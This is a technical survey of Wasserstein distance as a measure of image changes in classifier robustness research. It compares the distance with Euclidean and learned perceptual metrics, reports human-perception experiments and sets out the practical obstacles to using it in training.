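From three pixels onwards, the Euclidean distance doesn't depend on how far the bar has moved. This is a problem for any program that lines up two signals by reducing the distance between them in small steps, because no small step reduces it when the signals don't overlap. *The quadratic Wasserstein metric for inverse data matching* (Engquist, Ren and Yang, 2019) studies problems of this type, in which a model is adjusted until its predictions match measured data. It shows that for some of them, W2 gives an optimisation problem with better convexity, which makes a step-by-step search less likely to get stuck.

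### Rotations, zooms and blur

If a change to an image moves no mass by more than d pixels, the Wasserstein distance between the original and the result is at most d, because the change is itself a transport plan. *On the stability of scale-space metrics* (2026) calls such bounds "essentially tautological" for Wasserstein distances. They cover rotations, zooms and irregular warps, provided the change conserves mass. An ordinary zoom adds mass because it enlarges an object at the same brightness, so one has to rescale the brightness first.

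Rotating an image by an angle θ moves a unit of mass at distance r from the centre of rotation by 2r sin(θ/2), or about one pixel when r = 12 pixels and θ = 5 degrees. These displacements give an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, but the true distance can be much lower. For example, a white disc rotated about its own centre looks the same as before, so the distance is zero even though the rotation moves nearly all the mass.

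Hamm and Korzeniowski explain why rotation has no simple formula. Under squared distance, rotating a shape that covers an area is not the optimal way to move its mass, and the optimal plan depends on the shape. They derive a lower bound from how widely the mass spreads in each direction. For a thin line turned about its midpoint by up to 90 degrees, this bound equals the total squared distance the rotation moves the mass, so the rotation is optimal. For a disc the bound is zero, and most objects fall between these two cases.

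In *Wassmap*, Hamm, Henscheid and Kang (2022) prove that the W2 distance between an image and its mass-conserving zoom by a factor c is |c − 1| times the root-mean-square distance of the mass from the centre of the zoom. If this root-mean-square distance is 12 pixels, enlarging the image by 5% gives a W2 distance of 0.6 pixels.

Blur spreads the brightness of each pixel over a small patch. The W1 distance between the original and blurred images is therefore at most the average distance from the centre of the patch, which is 1.07 pixels for an even blur over three-by-three pixels. A single white pixel on black reaches this maximum. Blurring an evenly grey area adds nothing to the W1 distance, because each pixel gains as much brightness from its neighbours as it loses to them.

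### Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, applied fixed shifts, rotations and Gaussian blurs to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and averaged the resulting distances. Shifts are given as percentages of the image width (28 pixels for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10), and blurs as the width of the blurring patch in pixels.

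| Change | MNIST, Euclidean | MNIST, W1 | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | CIFAR-10, W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 5% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Shift 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Rotation 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur 3 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| Blur 5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
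| Blur 7 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

W1 grows roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation, as Hu and colleagues note, while Euclidean distance grows more slowly. When the shift becomes four times as large, W1 rises by a factor of 4.2 on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10, but Euclidean distance only doubles. For rotations, W1 rises by a factor of 3 on MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10, and Euclidean distance again about doubles.

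The two measures also rank perturbations differently. On CIFAR-10, the strongest blur is a smaller change than the 5% shift by Euclidean distance (31.3 against 41.0) but more than twice as large by W1 (2.2 against 1.0). Similarly, in Wang and Bovik's portraits of Einstein, an obviously blurred picture is closer to the original by Euclidean distance than one with a barely noticeable shift. W1 correctly ranks the blur as the larger change, at least on average.

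The Euclidean figures for CIFAR-10 go up to 82.6, but the largest possible distance between two such images is 55.4 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues must have used another brightness scale, so only the ratios are informative. They also define the Wasserstein distance between colour images as the sum over the three colour channels. If the CIFAR-10 figures follow that definition, the average movement is a third of the number in the table.

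The W1 figures for shifts are also lower than the formula predicts. On MNIST, shifts of 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 pixels give W1 values of 1.0, 2.2 and 4.2. Brightness lost at the edge or rounding to whole pixels could explain some of the gap, but the description of the measurement isn't enough to confirm either.

On CIFAR-10, all of these changes are large compared with the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 that Wong and colleagues use. The smallest CIFAR-10 figure in the table is 0.8, and even a third of that is well outside the ball. Moving a white object on a black background by one pixel gives a distance ten times the radius, which bears on whether training on such a ball could make a classifier robust to shifts. Hu and colleagues also point out that Wong and colleagues, to save time, let mass move only within a small window around each pixel, and a five-by-five window cannot represent a shift of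 more than two pixels.

### Halfway images

The two measures also differ in which image lies halfway between two others. With Euclidean distance, it is their pixel-by-pixel average. For the white bar and its copy ten pixels away, this average has two half-bright bars, one in each original position. Along the path from one image to the other, the first bar fades out while the second fades in.

With W2, the optimal transport plan moves every unit of mass in a straight line from its old position to its new one, and we get the halfway image by stopping each unit at its midpoint. The result is a single bar at full brightness, five pixels along. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* proves that the W2 distance along such a path grows at a constant rate, so the halfway image is exactly half the total distance from each end. There can be several halfway images if there are several optimal plans.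 The midpoint may also fall between two pixels, and we then have to round or blur the result.

Unlike W2, W1 does not favour movement over fading. Both halfway images, the moved bar and the faded pair, are at a W1 distance of 5 from each end. Under W2 the moved bar is again at 5, but the faded pair is at about 6.6, so the path through the faded pair is longer. Fading halfway halves the W1 distance because W1 depends only on the difference between the two images and scales in proportion to it. A W1 ball therefore contains images with faint ghost copies of an object as readily as images in which the object has shifted slightly.

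Wassmap uses the shift formula to find the positions of objects from only the distances between images. It computes the Wasserstein distance between every pair of images in a collection, then applies multidimensional scaling, a standard method that represents each image as a point and arranges the points so that the distances between them match the computed ones. If the images are shifted copies of one picture, the distance between any two equals the distance between their positions, so the resulting map reproduces the true positions, except that the whole map may be rotated, mirrored or moved. Hamm and colleagues prove this for continuous pictures and extend it to pictures made of separate points of mass, such as pixels.

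One experiment used images of a white disc of radius 1 at 25 positions on a five-by-five grid with sides of length 2. Wassmap recovered a regular grid of the right size, turned by some angle. Multidimensional scaling with Euclidean distance gave a warped grid at the wrong scale, as did Isomap, which measures distances along chains of neighbouring images. Both methods still did fairly well because the discs overlapped.

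Hamm and colleagues then used two blocks of 36 positions, separated by a gap of ten units. Wassmap recovered both blocks and the gap. The Euclidean map was skewed and put several different images on the same point, and the Isomap result was mostly incoherent. The overlap formula predicts this, since all pairs of non-overlapping discs are equally far apart in Euclidean distance.

Hamm and colleagues also rotated an ellipse about a point outside it. Every method arranged the images in a circle, but only Wassmap got the circle's size right. They have no proof of this result. On 250 handwritten 1s, 2s, 7s and 9s from MNIST, the Wassmap plot separated the digits more clearly than the Euclidean one, which mixed up 7s and 9s. They judged this from the plots and did not measure classification accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from simple white shapes on black, where the conditions of the shift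 formula hold.

### Fine detail

Mass that only has to go to the next pixel is cheap to move, so Wasserstein distance gives little weight to fine detail. Take a row of 32 grey pixels with brightness 0.5. Raise half of them by 0.05 and lower the other half by 0.05. The Euclidean distance is 0.28 regardless of which pixels go up. W1 depends strongly on the arrangement:

- If lighter and darker pixels alternate, 5% of the mass moves by one pixel, and W1 is 0.05.
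- If the left half is lighter and the right half darker, 5% of the mass moves by 16 pixels, and W1 is 0.8.

A faint difference in brightness across the whole frame produces a Wasserstein distance sixteen times as large as stripes of the same strength do. Wong and colleagues' greyed six-pixel image is an extreme case.

For small changes to a smooth picture there is a formula for this discount. One can write any change as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the frame once to fine ones that alternate every pixel. The squared Euclidean distance adds up the strengths of all the waves with equal weight. On an evenly lit picture of brightness b, the squared W2 distance is approximately

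(1/b) × Σ over waves of strength / (2π × frequency)²

A wave with ten times the frequency and the same amplitude contributes a hundredth as much to the squared distance, because mass travels from the dark parts of a wave to the bright parts, and these are closer together in a finer wave. Mathematicians call the square root of the sum over all the waves a negative Sobolev norm. For unevenly lit images, *Computational Optimal Transport* gives a version weighted by the image's brightness. The same perturbation then has a different size on different images, which complicates using the formula in a training loss.

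This is an approximation for small changes, but related bounds hold more widely. *On a linearization of quadratic Wasserstein distance* (2022) cites a theorem by Peyre for pictures whose brightness stays between two positive limits a and b. W2 then lies between the unweighted norm divided by √b and that norm divided by √a. The theorem isn't useful for pictures with black areas, where a is zero. *The Equivalence of Fourier-based and Wasserstein Metrics on Imaging Problems* (2020) shows that W2 agrees, up to constant factors, with a distance computed from frequencies if the two distributions have the same centre of mass.

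W2 gives less weight to fine detail, which helps when that detail is noise and hurts when it matters. Engquist and colleagues found that using W2 for data matching made the reconstruction robust to high-frequency noise but reduced its resolution.

W1 can also be small for a change that alters what a picture means, because the change involves little mass. The calculator-style 8 from the previous section has 27 white pixels, and erasing three of them turns it into a 9. To keep the total mass equal, the brightness of the erased stroke must spread over the remaining pixels. The W1 distance for this change is about 0.43, while the distance for moving the whole 8 by one pixel is 1. Under Euclidean distance, the shift was about three times as large as the change of digit. Under W1, it is still more than twice as large, so W1 reduces this error somewhat but does not fix it.

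### Noise

Lager and colleagues worked out how much random noise, which is largely fine detail, adds to each distance. Suppose an image has n by n pixels and the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of σ. The Euclidean distance between the clean and noisy images is then about nσ. Both this distance and W1 grow in proportion to σ, but W2 grows with the square root of σ, so quadrupling σ only doubles W2. In tests on 32-by-32 microscopy images, W2 grew at very nearly the predicted rate.

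The square root comes from the pixel grid. Noise leaves small surpluses and shortages at neighbouring pixels, and a surplus of mass δ has to move at least one whole pixel. Moving it one pixel adds δ × 1² to the squared distance, and taking the root gives √δ. *Optimal Transport Based Seismic Inversion* (2020) states a theorem in which W2 grows in proportion to the noise, but its signal is continuous, so mass can move by a fraction of an interval. Robustness research puts the mass on pixels, so the result of Lager and colleagues applies.

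The square root is only partly the advantage that Lager and colleagues present it as. It rises steeply near zero, so W2 reacts strongly to the first traces of noise and more slowly after that. They also ran a better test, which checks whether noise hides real differences between images. They added independent noise to two different microscopy images and measured how much noise it took to move the distance between them away from its original value. Euclidean distance changed first, then W1, then W2.

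Another experiment compared a clean image with a noisy copy and with a copy shifted by three or eight pixels. The noise level had to be about 3.5 times higher under W2 than under W1 for the noisy copy to be as far from the clean image as the shifted one. W2 squares the distances moved, which gives the long moves of a shift more weight relative to the one-pixel moves that noise requires.

They also simulated 20 noisy electron-microscope pictures of a protein in different shapes and positions. The Euclidean distances between the pictures became essentially random, while W1 and W2 preserved the overall pattern of the distances measured without noise. But cryo-electron microscopy images have far more noise than ordinary photographs, so the benefit for image classifiers may be smaller.

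### Backgrounds and the edges of the frame

In some of these tests, adding noise reduced the W2 distance between sparse images, such as two black images that each have one bright pixel, in positions far apart. Lager and colleagues explain that specks of noise between the two positions act as stepping stones. Instead of sending mass all the way across, the optimal plan moves it to a nearby speck, moves that speck's mass to the next one, and so on. The squared distances of ten one-pixel moves add up to 10 × 1² = 10, compared with 10² = 100 for a single ten-pixel move. The specks don't reduce W1 in this way because it uses unsquared distances, which total 10 either way.

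A background that isn't black has the same effect on W2. It also lowers W1, because when we scale an image to a total mass of 1, a bright background takes up most of the mass and a moving object accounts for little of it. The table shows a bar three pixels wide that moves ten pixels along a row of 30.

| Bar | Background | Euclidean | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Black | 2.45 | 10 |
| White | Mid-grey | 1.22 | 0.91 |
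| Black | White | 2.45 | 1.11 |

The grey background halves the Euclidean distance but divides W1 by eleven. Swapping black and white leaves the Euclidean distance unchanged and divides W1 by nine. These results don't contradict the shift formula, which applies when the whole image shifts, because here the bar moved and the background did not. But a viewer sees an object move ten pixels in all three cases. The same movement uses up far less of a Wasserstein radius for black print on white paper than for MNIST's white-on-black digits.

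When a photograph as a whole shifts, some of it leaves the frame and something else has to fill the gap on the other side. The choice of filling can matter more than the shift:

- **Black filling, with the rest scaled up to restore the total mass.** An evenly grey image that shifts by s pixels costs s/2, because the mass at one edge moves by s, the mass at the other edge does not move at all, and the rest falls in between.
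- **Repeating the pixels at the edge.** The same grey image doesn't change, so the cost is zero.
- **Wrapping around, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left.** If a white bar touches the right edge of a black row of 30 pixels, shifting it by one pixel costs 9, because a third of its mass has to cross almost the entire row.

In their theory, Lager and colleagues avoid the last problem by treating opposite edges of the frame as neighbours, so that wrapped mass travels only one pixel. Robustness papers that use the plain distance on the grid cannot do this, and their results for shifted photographs are comparable only if they fill the gap left by the shift in the same way.

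## Does Wasserstein distance match human judgement better?

Wong and colleagues argued for Wasserstein distance partly because moving pixel mass "naturally" covers scaling, rotation, translation and distortion. Calculations for shifted images support this argument, but only experiments with viewers can show whether the distance matches human perception in general, and there is little direct evidence. One careful experiment found that earth mover's distance matches human perception poorly, although it probably tested a version that doesn't account for pixel positions. The transport-based measures with the best results compare patches or network features instead of moving brightness across the image.

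### An experiment on just-noticeable changes

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people when they first noticed a change to an image. If a distance matches perception, images with only just noticeable changes should all be equally far from the original, whatever the type of change. Unlike the labelling test by Sharif and colleagues, this test doesn't require choosing a radius in advance.

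The experiment used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels in three colour channels (268,203 values). For each photograph, Sen and colleagues prepared ten perturbation directions, which are patterns of change that a viewer can make stronger or weaker. They made eight by hand. These raised dark values and lowered light ones by the same number of levels in a chosen part of the image, which could be a single red value, scattered dots, a central rectangle, the area around the animal's eyes or every value in the image. The other two came from standard attacks on a classifier.

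The 68 participants, recruited online, pressed an arrow key to strengthen the pattern one step at a time and submitted the image as soon as they noticed a difference. In four extra trials, included to check attention, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four. The handmade patterns ended at 128 levels, and participants who still saw no difference could give up. About half gave up when only one value changed.

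No measure gave the same value in every direction. The table shows some of the comparisons. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute pixel differences, and "features" are the activations in the last hidden layer of a neural network.

| Measure | Photograph | Median at the point of noticing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | Panda | 8,928 for scattered dots, 1,068,581 for an attack | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
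| Euclidean | Macaw | 1,049 for an attack, 4,402 for the whole image | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Infinity-norm | Cat | 12 for a large rectangle, 35 for a small one | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Earth mover's | Cat | far higher for the whole image than for a small rectangle | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 1 − SSIM | Panda | different for the whole image and an attack | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Euclidean on features | Macaw | 1.8 for scattered dots, 13.6 for an attack | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² |

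No pixel norm can explain the result of one comparison on the cat picture. Two patterns each changed 288 red values, one around the eyes and the other scattered over the picture. Any pixel norm gives the two patterns the same size at equal strength, but people noticed the change around the eyes at a median strength of 37 levels and the scattered change at 62 (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶).

The 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the differences and takes the cube root, varied least over the whole experiment but was still a poor fit. In the published version of *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) divided each measure's largest median by its smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1. For the panda, the 3-norm scored 17.8 and the infinity-norm 14, while Euclidean distance scored 143, structural similarity about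 28,000 and earth mover's distance about 68,000. These ratios come from three photographs and ten patterns, and adding patterns could raise them but not lower them.

### Which earth mover's distance was it?

Earth mover's distance did very badly in this test, but it seems to be a different distance from the one that Wong and colleagues use. The formula in both versions of the paper treats the images as histograms and integrates |a − b| over pairs of single numbers. Since a pixel's position takes two numbers, a and b are probably brightness values. If so, mass moves between brightness levels rather than between positions in the image.

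The published ratios fit this reading. If mass moves along the brightness scale, changing one value by ten levels adds ten units to the distance, as it does under the 1-norm, apart from a constant factor. Changing the whole image adds slightly less than the 1-norm suggests, because some dark values rise past light values that are falling, and the optimal plan can pair them differently. The ratio for earth mover's distance should therefore be slightly below the ratio for the 1-norm. For the panda it is 68,457 against 73,853, and for the cat 42,919 against 46,460. Across all three photographs and both of the methods Sen and colleagues used to estimate the thresholds, it is between 92% and 98% of the 1-norm's. (For the macaw, this assumes that a printed 499,559 is a misprint for 49,559, the figure the other norms imply.) If mass moved across the pixel grid instead, the distance would also depend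 on how far apart the light and dark areas of each photograph are, so there is no reason to expect it to follow the 1-norm this closely.

The experiment also left out the changes that Wasserstein distance handles best, such as shifting the picture. Participants were told that only pixel values would change, with no rotation, cropping or other transformation.

The result is therefore weak evidence against Wasserstein distance on the grid, though that distance would probably have failed too. Participants noticed the whole-image change to the panda at a median of 9.5 levels, or about 2.5 million levels summed over all the values. If the lightened and darkened parts roughly balance, half of this amount has to move by at least one pixel, so the W1 distance (before scaling the total mass to 1) is at least about 1.3 million. A single value changes by at most 128 levels, and the mass can travel at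 most about 420 pixels, so the W1 distance for that change is at most about 54,000. Both changes are just noticeable, yet the W1 distance is at least twenty times as large for the whole-image change. Like the 1-norm, W1 adds up faint changes over the whole picture, which people do not seem to do when they compare images.

### Cheap changes that people notice

Turning the calculator-style 8 into a 9 gave only a small W1 distance, although W1 did somewhat better there than Euclidean distance. A 2 drawn in the same way has 21 white pixels, and moving its lower left stroke to the right-hand side turns it into a 3. Three pixels move by four columns each, so the W1 distance is 3 × 4 / 21 ≈ 0.57. Moving the whole 2 by one pixel is harmless, but gives a W1 distance of 1, which is 1.75 times as large. The Euclidean distances are √18 for the shift and √6 for the change of digit, a factor of 1.73, so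 W1 is no improvement for this pair.

In Wasserstein distance, the 3 is closer to the 2 than a copy of the 2 shifted by one pixel. Any ball around the 2 that is large enough to include the shifted copy therefore also includes the 3.

Moving brightness a short distance can also produce an obvious mark. In a 32 by 32 pixel image at uniform half brightness, moving all the brightness from a four by four pixel square onto the pixels next to it creates a black square with a white border. The W1 distance is about 0.02, a fifth of the radius that Wong and colleagues use on CIFAR-10. The Euclidean distance is about 2.8, more than five times the standard radius of 0.5. The Euclidean ball therefore excludes this change, while the Wasserstein ball allows it.

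Wasserstein distance also fails to match human judgement on eyes and sharp edges. People are quick to notice changes to eyes, but the ground cost between two pixels is the same whether they belong to a face or a wall. People also seem to notice new edges, while Wasserstein distance adds no penalty for the edge itself. When Sen and colleagues changed a large rectangle in the middle of the panda picture, participants noticed at a median of 6 levels. When the same change covered the entire image, including the rectangle, they noticed only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the rectangle's border gave it away.

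### Transport between patches

One way to keep the tolerance for shifts without these drawbacks is to cut both images into small patches and match each patch in one with a similar patch in the other, instead of moving brightness between positions. The patches then serve as the mass, and the ground cost is the difference in content between two patches, regardless of their positions.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiscale Sliced Wasserstein Distances as Perceptual Color Difference Measures*, built such a measure for judging how different the colours of two photographs look. It compares every patch of 11 by 11 pixels at five scales, from fine to coarse. Matching patches directly is slow, so the method uses a shortcut called the sliced Wasserstein distance. It reduces each patch to a single number with a randomly weighted sum, sorts the numbers for each image and adds up the differences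 between numbers of equal rank. It repeats this with 128 sets of random weights and averages the results.

The test data are 30,000 pairs of photographs with human ratings of colour difference. About a third of the pairs are misaligned because the two pictures were taken with different phones. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the ratings. The last column covers misaligned pairs in which He and colleagues also shifted one picture by up to 5%.

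| Measure | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned, plus a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIEDE2000, a standard colour formula, pixel by pixel | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| LPIPS, a learned metric | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Overlap of colour histograms | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| DeepWSD, Wasserstein distance on network features | 0.54 | 0.06 | – |
| Sliced Wasserstein on patches | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

This is good evidence that people compare matching parts of two pictures even when the parts are in different places, but it isn't evidence for Wasserstein distance in particular. DeepWSD also uses Wasserstein distance and does worst of all on misaligned pairs, while a plain histogram comparison, which uses neither transport nor positions, still does fairly well. The ratings also concern only colour. The patch measure scores 0.84 even after one picture has been flipped left to right, so it is suitable for comparing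 colour but not for measuring how much an image has changed.

Several scales are necessary because different pictures can have matching patches at any one scale. He and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until its distance to a photograph was close to zero. The resulting image had visibly broken objects when they used only a few scales, but with five it looked identical to the photograph at 256 by 256 pixels.

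Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense*, brought transport between patches into robustness research. They object to transport on the pixel grid because it gives a positive distance when two parts of an image swap places, while their internal Wasserstein distance gives zero. They treat this as a sign that their distance captures meaning. That is plausible for a landscape but clearly false for a face, or for a written number, where swapping digits can turn 12 into 21.

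The attack by Wang and colleagues shows that images can change a lot while this distance stays small. It fooled two ImageNet classifiers, and adversarially trained versions of both, at least 99% of the time. The altered versions of one volcano photograph contain one or more volcanoes, which vary in size and position. Wang and colleagues report that the internal distance between the altered images and their originals is close to zero on average, which they take as support for high visual similarity. The images do expose real errors, since most people would still label them "volcano", but nobody would call them slight alterations of the same photograph.

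### Transport between features

*Wasserstein Distortion* (Qiu, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that takes position into account, but less strictly. At every point, it collects the features in the surrounding area of each image, giving less weight to those farther away. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between the two collections and averages the results over all points. A parameter σ controls the width of the area. The measure compares the images point by point when σ is zero, and compares only their texture when σ is large, so one patch of grass can replace another.

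The idea comes from models of human vision. People see exact detail at the centre of gaze, but towards the edge of the visual field they pick up only summary statistics over larger and larger areas. Equal weights can miss changes to an image. If a row of pixels repeats the values a, b, c and the measure weights any three neighbours equally, every group of three contains the same values, so the measure gives a distance of zero when the row shifts by one pixel. Qiu and colleagues prove that suitable weights, such as ones that fall off geometrically, prevent such failures.

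In *Good, Cheap, and Fast*, Ballé, Versari and colleagues (2024) tested how well Wasserstein distortion predicts human judgement. They compressed 41 photographs with ten methods at several file sizes and asked raters which of two results looked more like the original. Wasserstein distortion predicted 72.9% of 16,659 choices, compared with 70.0% for LPIPS and 61.3% for PSNR, a rescaled mean squared error that ranks images as Euclidean distance does. Raters agree with each other about 80% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. When Ballé and colleagues averaged over all photographs to compare the methods overall, Wasserstein distortion had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.71 for LPIPS and 0.36 for PSNR.

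Some of the compressed images came from a program designed to minimise Wasserstein distortion, so a test on other kinds of damage would be more convincing. Ballé and colleagues also use a very simple form of "transport", comparing only the mean and standard deviation of each local collection, so we can infer little from the measure's success about moving brightness over a pixel grid.

Wasserstein distance can also miss a change of meaning. With the same σ everywhere, the program treated the lettering on a camera lens as texture and made it unreadable. Ballé and colleagues fixed this by reducing σ where a second network predicted people would look.

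### How often learned metrics agree with people

LPIPS and its successors compare images using the features of a neural network trained on images, and adjust the comparison to fit human choices. Much of the data comes from BAPPS, which *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes as a collection of about 484,000 human judgements. In the main BAPPS task, people see a small image patch and two distorted versions, and choose the version that is more similar to the original. DreamSim (2023) uses human judgements of synthetic images to capture similarity in content and layout as well as fine detail.

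Agreement rates from different tests are not comparable, because they depend on how hard the choices are. *FoMo* (2026) measures similarity by the step at which a generative model's path to a new image branches off from its path to the original. People agreed with its ordering 64.3% of the time when the branching points of two image pairs were within ten steps of each other, and 99.8% when they were more than forty steps apart.

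Disagreement among people also limits how often a metric can match human judgement. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) computes the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same answer. If 80% of people choose one image and 20% the other, this chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A metric that always picks the majority's choice would agree with a random rater 80% of the time, the highest rate possible for any metric.

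Scores are much higher in *JLD* (2026) than in the work of Ballé and colleagues because the choices are easier. *JLD* uses 387,603 comparisons between distorted versions of the same photograph, and includes only those in which the human ratings differ significantly. Its new measure agrees with people on 93.3% of them, and DISTS, a learned metric that tolerates changes of texture, agrees on 93.0%. LPIPS reaches 82.9%, PSNR 81.2% and SSIM 78.4%. PSNR is calculated from Euclidean distance, so Euclidean distance is nearly as good as LPIPS here. On BAPPS, the best agreement score in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) is 0.688, partly because each comparison has only five judgements. DreamSim leads on a third collection, NIGHTS.

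*A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) presents a hand-designed measure that compares shapes and colours without a deep network. On BAPPS, it matches human choices better than the other simple measures tested and comes close to the deep ones.

For robustness research, a metric must also measure how large a change is, and training on choices between two images does not directly provide this. *UniSlider* (2026) tested metrics on this using image edits such as "make it winter" at four strengths. It collected 538 judgements of which edit changed the picture more and used them to build a scale of perceived change. DreamSim and a newer metric, TPIPS, matched the scale best, followed by LPIPS. Their values also grew roughly in proportion to the perceived change. These edits are far larger than the perturbations in robustness benchmarks, so the result may not hold for barely visible changes.

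None of these scores is for Wasserstein distance on the pixel grid, so they can't show where it would rank. They do show that there may be no single right answer. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* lets the user name the aspect to compare, such as the position of a cup's handle, because two pictures can be alike in one respect and different in another. *CLPIPS* (2026) notes that current metrics still don't fully match the judgements people make for a particular task, and that users differ.

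### What learned metrics give up

A learned metric is itself a neural network, with the same weaknesses. LPIPS lost nearly all its correlation with the colour ratings when the pictures were misaligned and slightly shifted, the same failure that leads people to look for an alternative to Euclidean distance. Learned metrics are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the network's features differed by 13.6 for a barely noticeable attack on the macaw picture and by only 1.8 for barely noticeable dots. The difference was larger for the attack because it had targeted that same network.

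The opposite error, rating images as close when people see them as different, is more dangerous in a perturbation set because an attacker can search for such images. The search may expose a fault in the metric that is mistaken for a fault in the classifier. A pixel norm often fails to match human judgement too, but its errors are easy to work out from the formula.

Learned metrics also make the search harder, because they lack the simple projections of pixel norms. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, explain that attackers have usually added such a distance to the loss as a penalty and tried many weights, and that the best weight can vary by orders of magnitude from image to image. Their method instead adjusts the weight during the search. It works directly with LPIPS without a projection formula, and takes a similar amount of computation to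 earlier attacks, or less.

LipSim, a metric from 2024, addresses the weakness against attacks by limiting how quickly the network's output can change as the image changes. This gives a provable bound on how far a small perturbation can move the score. *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) uses LipSim rather than SSIM or LPIPS to score generated pictures. The bound guarantees that the score is stable, but its agreement with people still depends on the human choices used in training.

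## What makes Wasserstein distance hard to use in a training objective?

During training, a program must compute the distance between two images millions of times, along with the gradient of that distance, which is used to decide how to change each pixel. With Euclidean distance, both take little more than one subtraction per pixel. Wasserstein distance is defined only for images of equal total mass, requires solving an optimisation problem, and can have many valid gradients at the same point. These problems all have remedies, but most of them change what the distance measures.

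### Equal mass hides brightness

Scaling every image to a total mass of 1 removes differences in overall brightness from the distance, but the classifier still receives the unscaled image. Hu and colleagues exploited this by dividing every pixel value in the MNIST test set by 30. The dimmed digits are at distance zero from the originals, so they lie inside a Wasserstein ball of any size around them. A classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein perturbations misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits.

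The attack used in that training multiplied its results by the original total mass, so it never dimmed a digit. Hu and colleagues made this a rule by requiring a perturbed image to have the same total mass as the original, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The rule closes the loophole by excluding all brightness changes. Even a photograph brightened by one grey level, which nobody would notice, is outside the ball at any radius.

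The limit on pixel values also causes problems. A white pixel already has the maximum value of 1, so a transport plan that sends more mass there pushes it above the limit. With pixel norms, the usual fix is to clip such values back to 1. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) point out in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* that clipping destroys mass, which leaves the Wasserstein distance undefined. Rescaling the clipped image to make the masses equal again can increase the distance. In the stronger attacks by Hu and colleagues, clipped images exceeded the permitted radius by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. Both teams therefore built the pixel limits into the computation, which makes it slower.

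### Letting mass appear and disappear

Unbalanced transport drops the equal-mass condition and charges for the mismatch. Frogner, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss*, developed a version for training. Their mass was the score that a model gives to each possible label, and the ground cost was the difference in meaning between two labels, but the same formula works for pixels. The row sums of the plan no longer have to equal the first image, nor the column sums the second. Instead, each pixel adds a penalty

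γ × (w ln(w/z) − w + z)

where z is the mass the image has at that pixel, w is the mass the plan assigns to it, and γ sets the price of a mismatch. The penalty is zero when w = z. (The bracket is a generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.)

With this penalty, the distance between an image and a dimmed copy is no longer zero. If γ is the same for both images and we leave out the entropic term that Frogner and colleagues add for speed, an image and a copy 30 times darker are γ × (1 − √(1/30))² ≈ 0.67γ apart per unit of the original image's mass.

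The drawback is that the distance levels off for long movements. If one white pixel with mass 1 moves d pixels, the best plan carries only part of the mass and incurs the penalty on the rest, for a total of 2γ(1 − e^(−d/2γ)). With γ = 5, the total is 0.95 for a movement of one pixel, 6.3 for ten pixels and 9.5 for thirty, and it never exceeds 10. Euclidean distance also levels off, but much sooner. Raising γ delays the levelling off but again penalizes brightness changes heavily, so choosing γ means deciding how many pixels of movement should count as much as one unit of brightness.

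### Three colour channels

For colour images, Hu and colleagues scale each of the three channels to a total of 1 before adding up their distances. This hides differences in colour, just as scaling a whole image hides differences in brightness.

The equal-mass rule, as written, applies to the image as a whole, so it allows some visible color changes at zero distance. Suppose the red and blue channels of a photograph have the same total mass. Multiplying red by 1.2 and blue by 0.8 makes the picture visibly warmer but leaves its total mass unchanged. Provided that no pixel exceeds 1, the distance is zero because each channel is unchanged after it is normalized by its own total. Fixing the total of each channel separately would rule out this change.

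When transport is allowed only within each colour channel, the channels can move independently. The red part of a white object can go left while the green part goes right, which leaves coloured fringes, and the distance includes no extra penalty for the fringes. Allowing transport between channels would require setting a penalty for turning red into green, and it would make the transport plan nine times as large as the plan for a single channel.

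### The size of the plan

A 32 by 32 channel has 1,024 pixels, so its transport plan has about one million entries. A 224 by 224 channel, the usual size for ImageNet, has 50,176 pixels and about 2.5 billion entries, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Wu and colleagues note that the plan for a full ImageNet image does not fit in the memory of most graphics processors.

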